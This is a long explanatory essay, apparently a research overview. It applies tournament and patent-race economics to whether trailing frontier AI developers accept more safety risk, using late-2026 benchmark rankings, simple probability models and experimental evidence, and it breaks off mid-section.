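# Do AI developers that fall behind in a race take on more safety risk?

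## What it means for a developer to be behind and to take a safety risk

In economics, a tournament is a contest that rewards rank rather than absolute performance. Economists who study tournaments have long suspected that contestants who are losing take more risk. If only the top places are rewarded, a contestant far from the top has little to lose, and a bigger risk may be the only way to move up. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on mutual fund managers. Some people now apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI models, and ask whether a company that falls behind will accept more danger, for itself and for everyone else, to catch up.

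### How the contest works among fund managers

A mutual fund pools the money of many investors, and a management company invests the pool for a yearly fee, usually a fixed percentage of it. The company therefore earns more when the pool grows, which happens mostly when new investors arrive. New investors put most of their money into the funds that ranked highest the previous year, while people already in a poor fund are slow to leave. The best-known rankings cover the calendar year, so the contest among funds ends on December 31. In June, every manager can look up an interim rank, which is a contestant's position partway through a contest, before the rewards arrive.

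An invented example shows why a losing fund manager might gamble. A $1 billion fund charges 1% a year, and in June it is six percentage points behind the leading fund. The fund that finishes first will attract $500 million of new money, worth $5 million a year in fees. A fund that finishes near the bottom will lose $50 million, worth $0.5 million a year in fees. Investors won't move money into or out of funds that finish in between. If the trailing manager buys what the leader owns, the gap stays at six points and the manager gains nothing. Suppose the manager instead makes a bet that is equally likely to beat the leader's portfolio by ten points or trail it by ten. On average the bet adds nothing to the fund's return, but it gives the manager an even chance of gaining $5 million in fees or losing $0.5 million, an average gain of $2.25 million.

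The bet raised variance, which is how widely a contestant's possible results are spread around the average. It paid on average because the reward was convex, meaning that it rises faster at the top than it falls at the bottom, so a wider spread of results raises the average reward. If a bad finish also cost the manager $5 million, the same bet would be worth exactly zero on average.

The manager in first place has the opposite incentive. A manager who is six points ahead in June can sell the riskier holdings to protect that lead until December. Economists call this reduction in risk lock-in. Studies of fund data do not all agree on whether real managers behave in either of these ways.

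### What carries over to AI, and what doesn't

Among AI companies, the leader is the developer with the most capable models at a given date, and a trailing developer is any other that is measurably behind it. The capability gap is the distance between a developer's best model and the best model available, in months or index points. Rank matters to these companies for some of the reasons it matters to funds. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and faced pressure to keep offering better models to justify those valuations.

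The AI race, though, has no set date for a final ranking, so a developer's interim rank is just its rank today. People disagree about whether the race will end at all. Those who expect the first company past some level of capability to stay ahead for good see an extremely convex reward, while those who expect several companies to keep trading places and sharing the market see a much flatter one and have less reason to predict that developers will gamble when they are behind.

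Safety risk is the chance that training, using or releasing a model causes serious harm, including to people outside the company. By contrast, when a fund manager's bet fails, the fund's own investors bear most of the loss. A developer can raise safety risk by releasing a model before testers have finished, or by letting a model work inside the company with little monitoring. In the worst cases, the harm is a shared hazard, meaning that it affects all competitors and the public, whoever caused it.

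The fund argument is only about variance, which is easy to confuse with safety risk. A developer that spends its computing budget on an untried training method raises its variance, because the model may be a breakthrough or a failure, but it may not endanger anybody. A developer that cuts two weeks from its testing raises safety risk but adds little variance, since it will almost certainly release its model sooner. Getting from "losing contestants want variance" to "losing developers neglect safety" requires the further premise that the long shots that could put a company back in front are also the dangerous ones, which is sometimes true but not true by definition.

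Outsiders judge how careful a developer is mostly from two kinds of document it publishes. A safety framework sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests and known risks. The developer writes both, so they may make its conduct look better than it was.

### Who is ahead in December 2026

Anthropic leads narrowly on the Intelligence Index, the most detailed public ranking of AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests other companies' models, launched the current version, the fifth, in late October. The index combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62, five points above its predecessor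 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). Google's best model, Gemini 4 Neon, scores 61 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

The top three companies' scores are within four points of each other. By comparison, Artificial Analysis scored a single model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest.

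The research group Epoch AI keeps a separate index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Hong (2026), writing for Epoch in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, put those two models at the top. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's figures, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174. Before the November releases, OpenAI had led the index, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The order still depends on the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first when Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, set 206 tasks in fields they consider the most valuable for advanced AI, such as chip design and finance.

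First place also changes hands quickly. On October 27 an Anthropic model led the Intelligence Index with 58. A day later a Google model took the lead with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and by November 11 Anthropic was back on top. Google had been well behind for much of the year. Its September model was its first large proprietary one in over seven months and scored 23 points higher than its predecessor on the version of the index then in use, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The last long lead was GPT-4's. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

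This turnover makes it harder to link a company's rank to its conduct. Developing a model takes months, so a company may plan a model while in first place and release it while in third.

Being third is not obviously ruinous either. Gemini 4 Neon scores about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 on coding tasks and costs less than half as much per task ($6.86 against $15.47 in tests by Artificial Analysis). If a company can sell a nearly-as-good model for less, its reward depends on price as well as rank, which is some reason to doubt that rewards in this market are as lopsided as in the fund example.

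### How far behind the rest are

The clearest estimates of a gap in time are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched or beat each open-weight model's score on a scale that Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over time. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, and an Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4.

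Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the lag in cyber capabilities, which bear more directly on safety, at six to seven months. In an older Epoch AI comparison, Chinese models of all kinds had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

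All of these numbers depend on the choice of method. A writer who publishes as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a trailing model usually falls between two earlier frontier models. Counting back to the stronger one makes the gap look too short, and counting back to the weaker one makes it look too long. The writer prefers to fit a smooth trend line and measure against that. On Epoch's scale, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so it was five months behind if measured from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight if measured from GPT-5. Raschka counts back to a model that matches or beats the score, so by this argument the 93 and 177 days are on the low side.

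Gaps measured in points also depend on which tests are used. When Artificial Analysis moved to the fifth version of its index, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12 because the tests had changed. Even then, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind overall, had the best score of any model on one of the nine evaluations, a set of tasks that models carry out in a computer terminal.

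Public rankings leave out models that outsiders cannot test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Edwards and Emberson (2026) add in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that companies hold back some of their strongest models for reasons of safety, business or competition, so the measured gap between open and closed models probably understates the real one. Among companies that keep their weights private, the error could go either way. For example, a company whose products rank third might have the best model in-house. Managers know their own unreleased models but can only guess at their rivals', and presumably their guess about the race, rather than a published index, would move them to hurry.

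### Three claims that people run together

People who say that falling behind makes AI developers dangerous may mean any of these:

- Trailing companies are less careful than leaders.
- A company becomes less careful when it falls behind.
- Trailing companies add more to the total danger.

Comparing companies at a single date can show whether those that are behind are less careful, but not why. A company with four safety researchers will probably write a thinner system card than one with forty, and it may also have a weaker model, both because it has less money. Being careful can also make a company look behind, since one that tests for an extra two months releases two months later.

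The fund argument supports the claim that a company changes when it falls behind. Testing that claim requires different evidence, comparing the same company before and after its rank dropped. It also requires a comparison with companies that kept their rank over the same period, since the whole industry might have loosened its practices at once.

Total danger depends on both how capable the models are and how careful the company is. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's safeguards have a 1% chance of failing badly, and a failure would do 100 units of harm. A trailing developer's safeguards have a 5% chance of failing, but its weaker model could do only 10 units. The trailing developer's expected harm is 0.5 units, half the leader's. If its model could do 20 units of harm, the two would be equal. With three companies four index points apart, the capability gap is too small to offset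 much carelessness by the second or third. The gap offsets more for a developer six months behind, unless it publishes its weights, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

There are three views of how a developer's rank affects the safety risks it takes. The first is that trailing developers accept risks a leader would refuse, because they have little to lose and a great deal to gain from first place. The second is that trailing developers are more cautious, because following the leader costs less than overtaking it and a serious accident would hurt them along with everyone else. The third is that competition presses on every developer, so the leader cuts corners to stay ahead just as the others do to catch up. The industry insiders and critics in the report by Mills mostly take this third view. They describe more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five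 years, which the leading companies can recoup only by outpacing their competitors, and they don't suggest that the pressure is any lighter on the leader.

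## The argument that trailing developers gamble

The idea that losing contestants gamble grew out of a theory about pay. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked why companies sometimes pay people for their rank rather than their output. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of a promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. They argued that the president's salary works as a prize, which gives everyone who might win it a reason to build skill.

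In their model, which economists usually cite from its 1981 journal version, a worker's output is skill plus luck, and the worker with the highest output wins. Skill takes effort to acquire, so workers acquire more when the gap between the winner's and loser's pay is larger. In the model, workers can't change how much luck varies. Lazear and Rosen mentioned that workers might be able to, but left that case for later.

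Bronars was the first to study this question, in 1987, according to *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024). Bronars noted that when two contestants can react partway through a contest, the leader gains by reducing risk and the follower gains by adding it. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (2002), Hvide let contestants choose both how hard to work and how much their results would vary, and found that they take too much risk and work too little. This fits the earlier model, where effort improves a worker's odds less when luck matters more.

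Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, applied the idea to companies doing research. Two firms run a race with no end date, and each chooses between a method with predictable results and one with widely varying results. Cabral gave conditions under which the leader picks the predictable method and the trailing firm picks the other because it has nothing to lose. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, found the same pattern among patient competitors once one is far enough ahead. They also found a condition under which both take risks while neither is far ahead.

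### The case with two contestants

Suppose that two AI developers will be compared on a future date, and only the one with the better model will get a prize. Let d be the leader's expected margin on that date. The actual margin follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean d and standard deviation s. The trailing developer wins if the actual margin is below zero, which is d/s standard deviations below the mean. The probability of that is Φ(−d/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve to the left of the point x standard deviations from its mean.

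If d equals s, the trailing developer wins with probability Φ(−1), or 16%. If it doubles s without improving its expected result, its chance rises to Φ(−0.5), or 31%, and the leader's falls from 84% to 69%. Doubling s again would raise the trailing developer's chance to 40%, but no amount of variance can raise it above 50%.

The bet helps because losing by a lot is no worse for the trailing developer than losing by a little. A wider spread makes its bad results worse, which does it no harm, and its good results better, which sometimes wins it the prize. A wider spread hurts the leader, because its good results would have won anyway and its bad results are now more likely to lose. If the two developers contribute equally to s and the leader removes its own part, the trailing developer's chance of winning drops from 16% to 8%. Chen and colleagues proved that when two contestants' results follow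 a symmetric curve with a single peak, the leader takes as little risk as possible and the follower takes as much as possible.

Because s depends on both developers, a trailing developer that starts out as unpredictable as its rival has to make its own result about 2.6 times as uncertain to double s. Gambling also helps very little when the race is nearly tied. If d is a tenth of s, doubling s raises the trailing developer's chance of winning from 46% to 48%.

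A trailing developer can add variance by doing something different from the leader. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, gave the example of two labs trying to make a better superconductor, each choosing a ceramic to work with. If they pick the same one, they both succeed or both fail, and the gap between them stays the same. The trailing lab therefore tends to choose the ceramic that the leader is less likely to pick, even if it is slightly less promising. On average this puts the trailing lab further behind, but it is the only way to catch up. When one ceramic is much better than the other, both labs choose it.

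The variance model explains why a trailing developer would prefer projects with a small chance of a large payoff, but not why it would prefer dangerous ones, because a trailing lab that picks the wrong ceramic harms nobody.

### Why cutting safety is a different bet

Cutting safety work almost certainly speeds a developer up, but it could cause an accident, and much of the harm would fall on other people. This makes the bet asymmetric, so the result about doubling s doesn't apply.

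A contestant who is losing may take a bet even at bad odds. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, modelled a contest in which two rivals pay a running cost to stay in, and the one in front can win the whole prize at any moment. Each can advance at a steady rate or make a risky move, which may be worse on average. Liu found that the follower always makes the risky move, however poor its average result, until it falls so far behind that it quits. If both sides advanced at the same steady rate, the gap would never close, and the follower would be paying to stay in a contest it couldn't win. The worse the risky move is on average, the sooner the follower quits. The leader advances steadily unless the risky move is better on average.

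Liu's risky moves can only set a contestant back, though. To represent an accident, return to the two developers with d equal to s. Suppose that a shortcut on safety gives whoever takes it extra speed worth 0.2s, and carries a 10% chance of an accident that forfeits the prize. (Both numbers are invented.)

If the leader takes the shortcut, its expected margin grows to 1.2s, and it wins 88.5% of the time when there is no accident. There is no accident 90% of the time, so its overall chance of winning is 79.6%, compared with 84.1% if it is careful.

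If the trailing developer takes the shortcut, the margin it has to overcome shrinks to 0.8s, and it wins 21.2% of the time when there is no accident. Including the risk of an accident, its chance of winning is 19.1%, up from 15.9% without the shortcut.

The extra speed raises both developers' chances of winning by about the same amount, 4.4 percentage points for the leader and 5.3 for the trailing developer. For a very small gain in speed the two figures would be identical, because the developers' chances always add up to 100% and a given shift in the margin moves the same amount of probability whichever developer causes it. The accident takes away a tenth of a developer's chance, which is 8.8 points for the leader but only 2.1 for the trailing developer.

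The same method gives the highest accident risk that each side would accept in exchange for that much speed:

| Expected gap | Leader accepts up to | Trailing developer accepts up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 14% |
| s | 5% | 25% |
| 2s | 0.9% | 37% |

In this model, the two developers disagree only about some shortcuts. With a gap of s, the leader would take a shortcut with up to a 5% chance of an accident, and the trailing developer would accept up to 25%. Both limits are lower when the shortcut saves less time. For one that saves 0.02s, they are about 0.6% and 3%. In both cases, the leader's limit is roughly a fifth of the trailing developer's.

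In this example, each developer's better choice also doesn't depend on what the other does. If the trailing developer takes the original shortcut, the leader wins 80.9% of the time by staying careful and 77.1% by copying it. The trailing developer does better with the shortcut whether or not the leader takes one.

The trailing developer's decision doesn't take into account what happens to everyone else. Suppose an accident destroys the prize for both companies. The trailing developer's chance of winning with the shortcut is still 19.1%, because it would get nothing after an accident either way. But the leader's chance falls from 84.1% to 70.9%. The shortcut therefore raises the trailing developer's chance by 3.2 points and lowers the leader's by 13.2, not counting any harm to the public.

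Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built this gap between private and total risk into a model of three labs. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, so each lab takes account of only part of the danger that its own speed adds. The labs also ignore losses to anyone else. Gan divided the extra catastrophe risk from racing between this neglect and competition for the prize. The split depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, competition accounted for 65% of the extra risk if full-speed development had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and 44% if it had a 25% chance. The labs in this model are identical, so it can't show whether a trailing lab would behave worse. It does suggest that rank-based rewards would matter a great deal even if labs bore more of the harm they cause.

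### What makes the motive stronger

A trailing developer has a stronger motive to gamble when the reward is more convex, meaning that the gap between first and second prize is larger. Doubling s raised the trailing developer's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. If first place is worth $100 billion and second place nothing, that increase is worth about $15 billion. If second place is worth $90 billion, the increase is worth $1.5 billion, and a modest cost would be enough to deter the developer.

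Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016) found that participants in experimental tournaments took more risk when a smaller share of them could win. Participants also relied on simple rules instead of working out what their rivals would do, so real contestants probably reason less carefully than the calculations above assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews other experiments and reports that people often take more risk when they have a low chance of winning.

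Races also differ in how decisive they are, meaning how much a small lead counts. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology and found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The two-developer model gives a similar result when the race is tied. If s falls by half, a shortcut that was worth 0.2s is worth 0.4 of the new s, and each side will accept a 24% chance of an accident instead of 14%. The change affects both sides equally, but a developer that then falls behind has more at stake.

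Investors can create a sharp cutoff without a single winner, for example by funding only the top three AI developers. The developer in fourth place then has the same reason to gamble as one in second place when only the winner gets a prize. A developer comfortably in second has a reason to play safe, even though it is not the leader, because the incentive depends on distance from the cutoff. Chen and colleagues found that their results also hold for contests like this, where the prize goes to a top group.

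Limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can't lose more than they have invested in it, is a separate cause. If an accident did $50 billion of damage, a developer worth $1 trillion could pay for all of it, but one worth $5 billion could pay for at most a tenth, and the victims, insurers or taxpayers would bear the rest. If the smaller company is also the one behind, it has less to gain from being careful than the leader does. The damage from a big enough catastrophe would exceed the value of any company, though, so the rule protects the leader's owners too.

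Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make a similar assumption about the companies themselves in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model of two competing firms, a disaster costs a firm only its own future profits. They point out that it would be easier to get firms to hold back if they also counted some of the losses to society.

Companies close to failure have a particularly strong reason to take risks. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The usual example is a nearly insolvent bank that makes long-shot loans because its owners keep the winnings, while its depositors or their insurer take the losses. An AI developer could be in the same situation. Suppose it owes lenders $1 billion next year, and a careful release would leave it with $900 million, all of which would go to the lenders. A rushed release has a one-in-four chance of leaving the company with $1.6 billion and otherwise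 leaves it with $500 million. The average outcome is worse, at $775 million, but the owners have a one-in-four chance of keeping $600 million. The lenders' expected payment falls from $900 million to $625 million.

This argument does not require a rival, because the company only has to clear a fixed bar. The journal article *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* advises contestants to make their results as variable as possible when in a weak position and as consistent as possible when in a strong one, whether they face a rival or a fixed target.

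However, a developer can be behind without being near failure. Google is in third place, but its advertising business is so profitable that it can afford to stay there for years. A company that was first on the index but had borrowed heavily to get there might be more desperate. So gambling for resurrection is a reason to worry about developers that are short of money, and about trailing developers only if they are also short of money.

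### Where the argument weakens

The calculations assume that a developer that has an accident loses only its chance at the prize. If it also loses something fixed, such as an existing business, the result reverses for developers far enough behind, whose chance at the prize was already small.

They also assume that the race ends on a known date. More can happen in a longer race, so s is larger when more time is left. A gap of three months might be trivial if the race will go on for ten years, but nearly impossible to close if it will end in a few months. A trailing developer therefore has more reason to gamble if its managers believe, rightly or wrongly, that a decisive moment is close.

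Whether a trailing developer gambles may depend on how far behind it is and how much it fears the other side winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology right away or wait until they understand it better. The trailing state cuts corners when the rivals are very hostile and it is fairly close to the leader. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. Companies usually fear a competitor's success less than hostile states do, since a company that comes second can still sell its product. So the result for moderately hostile rivals may apply better to most AI companies, except where managers believe that the winner will gain lasting power over everyone else.

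A trailing developer that races may not be adding risk. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which a firm that is behind always races at full speed, while the leader pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle. In their model, risk depends only on how far the most capable firm is above the safety threshold, so the trailing firm's speed adds no danger until it catches up. This assumption is reasonable for a developer working towards capabilities the leader already has under control. It doesn't fit a developer that skips its own tests, since a model slightly weaker than the best one can still do a lot of harm if its safeguards fail.

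Leaders may gamble too. *Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition* (Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck, 2008) studies a contest in which one player first chooses how much luck will affect the result, and then both players choose how hard to try. The weaker player is never worse off choosing high risk. If the prize is large, the stronger player may choose it as well, because the weaker one stops trying when the result depends mostly on luck. In a laboratory test, stronger players tended to play safe when risk could only endanger their position. There was weaker evidence that they gambled to discourage their rivals.

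The biggest complication is having more than two contestants. Cabral observed in 2000 that the leading boat in a two-boat sailing race can protect its lead by copying whatever the other boat does. A leader with several boats behind it can't copy them all.

Chen and colleagues worked out that with three or more contestants, the trailing ones still take as much risk as they can, but the leader reduces its risk only if its lead is large enough. Otherwise the leader gambles too, because it has to beat the best result among all its rivals, and one of them is more likely to get lucky when there are more of them.

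For example, suppose each contestant's result has a standard deviation of 1 if it gambles, and the leader is 0.2 ahead. Against one gambling rival, the leader wins 57.9% of the time by playing safe and 55.6% by gambling, so it plays safe. Against two such rivals, it wins 33.6% of the time by playing safe and 39.1% by gambling, so it gambles. If it were ahead of both by 2, it would play safe again, because it would win 95.5% of the time that way and 86.6% by gambling.

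Extra contestants also make safety shortcuts more attractive to everyone. In the earlier example, each of two tied developers would accept up to a 14% chance of an accident for the extra speed, while each of three tied developers would accept up to 20%. With three, each has only a one-in-three chance of winning, so it has less to lose from an accident.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are only four index points apart, so the AI race looks much more like the close three-way contest than the one with a clear leader. If so, the theory predicts that all three take risks and that the leader has little reason to be more careful than the other two. It predicts a difference between leaders and trailing developers mainly when one company has a long lead, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

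## The argument that trailing developers hold back

A trailing developer still has to spend heavily to stay in the race, and an accident can damage its existing business. If it has little chance of winning, it has little to gain from the spending or the risk, so it may do better to give up or find a cheaper way to make money than catching up.

### Giving up

In a patent race, firms pay for research, and the first to make a discovery collects most of the reward. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a tiny lead can end such a race almost immediately. In its simplest model, two firms pay the same running cost, one starts slightly earlier, and a firm with more experience is more likely to make the discovery on any given day. The patent is valuable enough to cover one firm's research, but not enough for both firms to continue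 until one succeeds.

As each firm gains experience, it approaches a point after which it would expect a profit even if its rival never quit. The firm that started earlier gets there first and from then on will never quit, so its rival would lose money by staying and would have to quit. Because the rival can foresee this, it quits at the beginning, even if its chance of making the discovery was almost as good as the leader's.

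The result changes if the trailing firm could still become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues gave the example of two-step research, with a preliminary invention followed by a patentable design. A firm that is behind on the first step may get lucky, finish it first and push the other firm out. In races like this, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the others drop out once one gets far enough ahead. AI research has many such steps, which is presumably one reason Google could return to the top.

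Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found a more gradual version of the same pattern, in which the leader tries harder than the follower and efforts rise as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached similar results for a two-stage race.

Laboratory tests support the theory only in part. Zizzo's test of the Harris and Vickers model, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports results closer to the theory, from 470 two-player races among 94 people. In each round, both players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and the first to collect 16 points won. In the longer races, average effort was 1.65 for tied players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. Players who started ahead won about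 95% of the time. In theory, players who started two or more points behind should have given up at once, but some kept putting in effort.

Discouragement reduces a developer's effort but does not necessarily reduce danger. A developer that gives up on the frontier trains fewer powerful models, and its rivals have less reason to hurry. But it may go on selling an older model, and the theory of patent races doesn't imply that it will test that model well. It may also gamble before giving up. In Liu's model, the follower takes long shots until it quits.

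### An accident that costs more than the prize

The earlier example had two developers and a shortcut worth 0.2s in speed, with a 10% chance of an accident that forfeits the prize. In this version, a developer that has an accident also loses something it already has, such as customers for its existing products, and this fixed loss is worth 10% of the prize.

Taking the shortcut raises a tied developer's expected reward from 50% of the prize to 51.1%, and that of a developer one s behind from 15.9% to 18.1%. A developer three s behind expects to gain 0.1% of the prize if it is careful and to lose 0.8% of it if it takes the shortcut, so it is careful. The break-even point is just under two s behind, where a careful developer has about a 2.4% chance of winning.

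The expected value of the fixed loss is the same at every gap, a tenth of 10%, or 1% of the prize. The developer gains less from extra speed as its chance of winning shrinks, and at a gap of around two s that gain falls below 1% of the prize.

The highest accident risk that a developer would accept in exchange for that much speed shows the pattern more fully:

| Developer's position | If an accident costs only the prize | If it also costs 10% of the prize |
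|---|---|---|
| 2s ahead | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| s ahead | 5% | 4% |
| Tied | 14% | 12% |
| s behind | 25% | 17% |
| 2s behind | 37% | 10% |
| 3s behind | 47% | 1% |

Without the fixed loss, developers accept more danger the further behind they are. With it, the danger they accept rises until they are about one s behind and then falls. A developer three s behind is almost as careful as one that is two s ahead.

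The break-even point depends heavily on how much a developer would lose in an accident beyond the prize itself. If that extra loss were only 1% of the prize, the break-even point would move out to about three s. If it were more than about 36%, no developer at any distance would take this shortcut.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a trailing state, and in this model, too, racing adds little to a state's chance of winning if it is far behind. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by a fixed factor. If the factor is two, racing raises a 50% chance of winning by 17 percentage points, a 10% chance by 8, and a 1% chance by only 1.

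Weightlifting provides evidence that risk-taking rises and then falls as competitors drop further behind. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters announce each weight before they attempt it, which shows how much risk they intend to take. The weights they chose rose by a total of 1.8 kg as their interim rank went from first to sixth, half the usual increase between attempts. Below sixth place the weights fell, and after 17th place lifters took no more risk than the leader. Genakos and Pagliero attribute the decline to the chance of catching up, which falls with each place.

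Rank may be only a proxy for how close the nearest rivals are. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, found that amateur bench-pressers attempted heavier weights when a rival just above or just below them meant their rank could change. Attempts to overtake a stronger rival failed more often. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is more relevant because it imitates an AI race, and participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

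Nobody has measured s for AI developers, so it is hard to say where each one is on the hump. The top three trade places so often that they are surely less than two s apart. A developer six months behind could be on either side of the peak.

### Companies under threat

The calculation assumes that managers weigh the odds. Other research holds that threats make organisations more conservative whatever the odds. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, reviewed studies of individuals, groups and organisations and argued that a threat to their vital interests affects all three similarly. People take in less information, a few senior people make more of the decisions, and the organisation falls back on what it already knows how to do.

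Organisations that fall back on familiar responses under threat don't necessarily become more cautious, because the familiar response isn't always the safe one. A company that has always released models quickly might keep doing so. Staw and colleagues also predicted the reverse of rigidity, with looser control and more disagreement with leaders, when people blame their own organisation for the trouble or don't expect to win. This could easily describe a lab that has fallen behind. Much of their evidence on individuals came from the 1940s and 1950s. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the four decades of research that followed Staw and colleagues' paper and concluded that scholars still need to clarify which kinds of threat make organisations rigid.

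Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, tested whether fear of ruin discourages risk-taking, using data on 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995. They treated factory expansion as the risky choice, since a shipyard is expensive and hard to sell if demand collapses. When profits fell below a company's own past level, small shipbuilders expanded less, while large ones either didn't react or expanded more. Audia and Greve argue that managers focus on whichever is closer, their target or the point at which the company fails. On this account, a bad year makes managers at a shipbuilder with 538 employees focus on avoiding failure, while managers at Mitsubishi, with 78,104, focus on getting back to their target.

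The finding seems to contradict gambling for resurrection, the idea that companies near failure take long shots. One possible reason is that managers lose their jobs if their company fails, much as fund managers fear dismissal after a bad year, while the profits from a successful long shot often go to owners who don't run the company. This reason for caution may be weaker at AI companies whose founders both own and run them.

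The shipbuilding evidence applies to AI only in part, for two reasons. First, managers reacted when profits fell short of their own company's past results, but profits below those of other shipbuilders had no clear effect on expansion. A fast-growing AI developer therefore might not feel threatened just because a rival is growing faster. Second, expanding a factory costs money, whereas skipping safety work saves it. A small developer trying to save cash might reduce risk by cancelling a large training run but also increase it by laying off its testers.

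### Cheaper ways to compete

A trailing developer can copy the leader, which has already shown what is possible, and can learn from the leader's public failures which safeguards don't work. The results of copying are also fairly predictable, so it isn't a gamble.

Being able to copy competitors doesn't necessarily slow the race. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, each player received an extra point in any round in which both did research, to represent knowledge that leaks between competitors. A player who did no research didn't get the extra point, because a firm needs its own skills to learn from a competitor. Players spent more in the round after they received such a point. The ability to copy may therefore keep a trailing developer in a race that it would otherwise leave.

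The leader can also offer a follower something for staying out of the most dangerous work. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact between states in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both states gain from keeping to it.

A developer that can't lead in capability could also try to lead in safety and reliability, since a bank or hospital may prefer a slightly weaker model that fails less often. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the firms that adopt its technology. In this model, a firm that could drive a competitor out of the market by investing beyond some threshold might invest just enough to do so, and the competitor that leaves invests nothing.

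Customers mostly pay for the kinds of safety they can notice. A bank will notice wrong answers, but it has little reason to pay for a model that is less useful to someone planning an attack on a stranger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that fall on third parties or are hard to trace. It also warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against faster ones. So the fact that developers can sell safety is a better reason to expect reliable products than to expect low safety risk.

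### Waiting or deploying

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states with a risky new technology, such as an AI weapon. The states' central choice is whether to wait. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in every period each has the same chance of moving up a level. The relevant case starts with the leader at level 2 and the trailing state at level 1.

A state that deploys the technology in a given period can choose the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states, and either event ends the game. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any danger, which is the reason to wait.

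A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1. Winning doesn't reduce it, and losing reduces it by an amount e between 0 and 1, called enmity. If e is 0.1, a state hardly minds if its rival wins. If e is 0.9, losing is almost as bad as a disaster.

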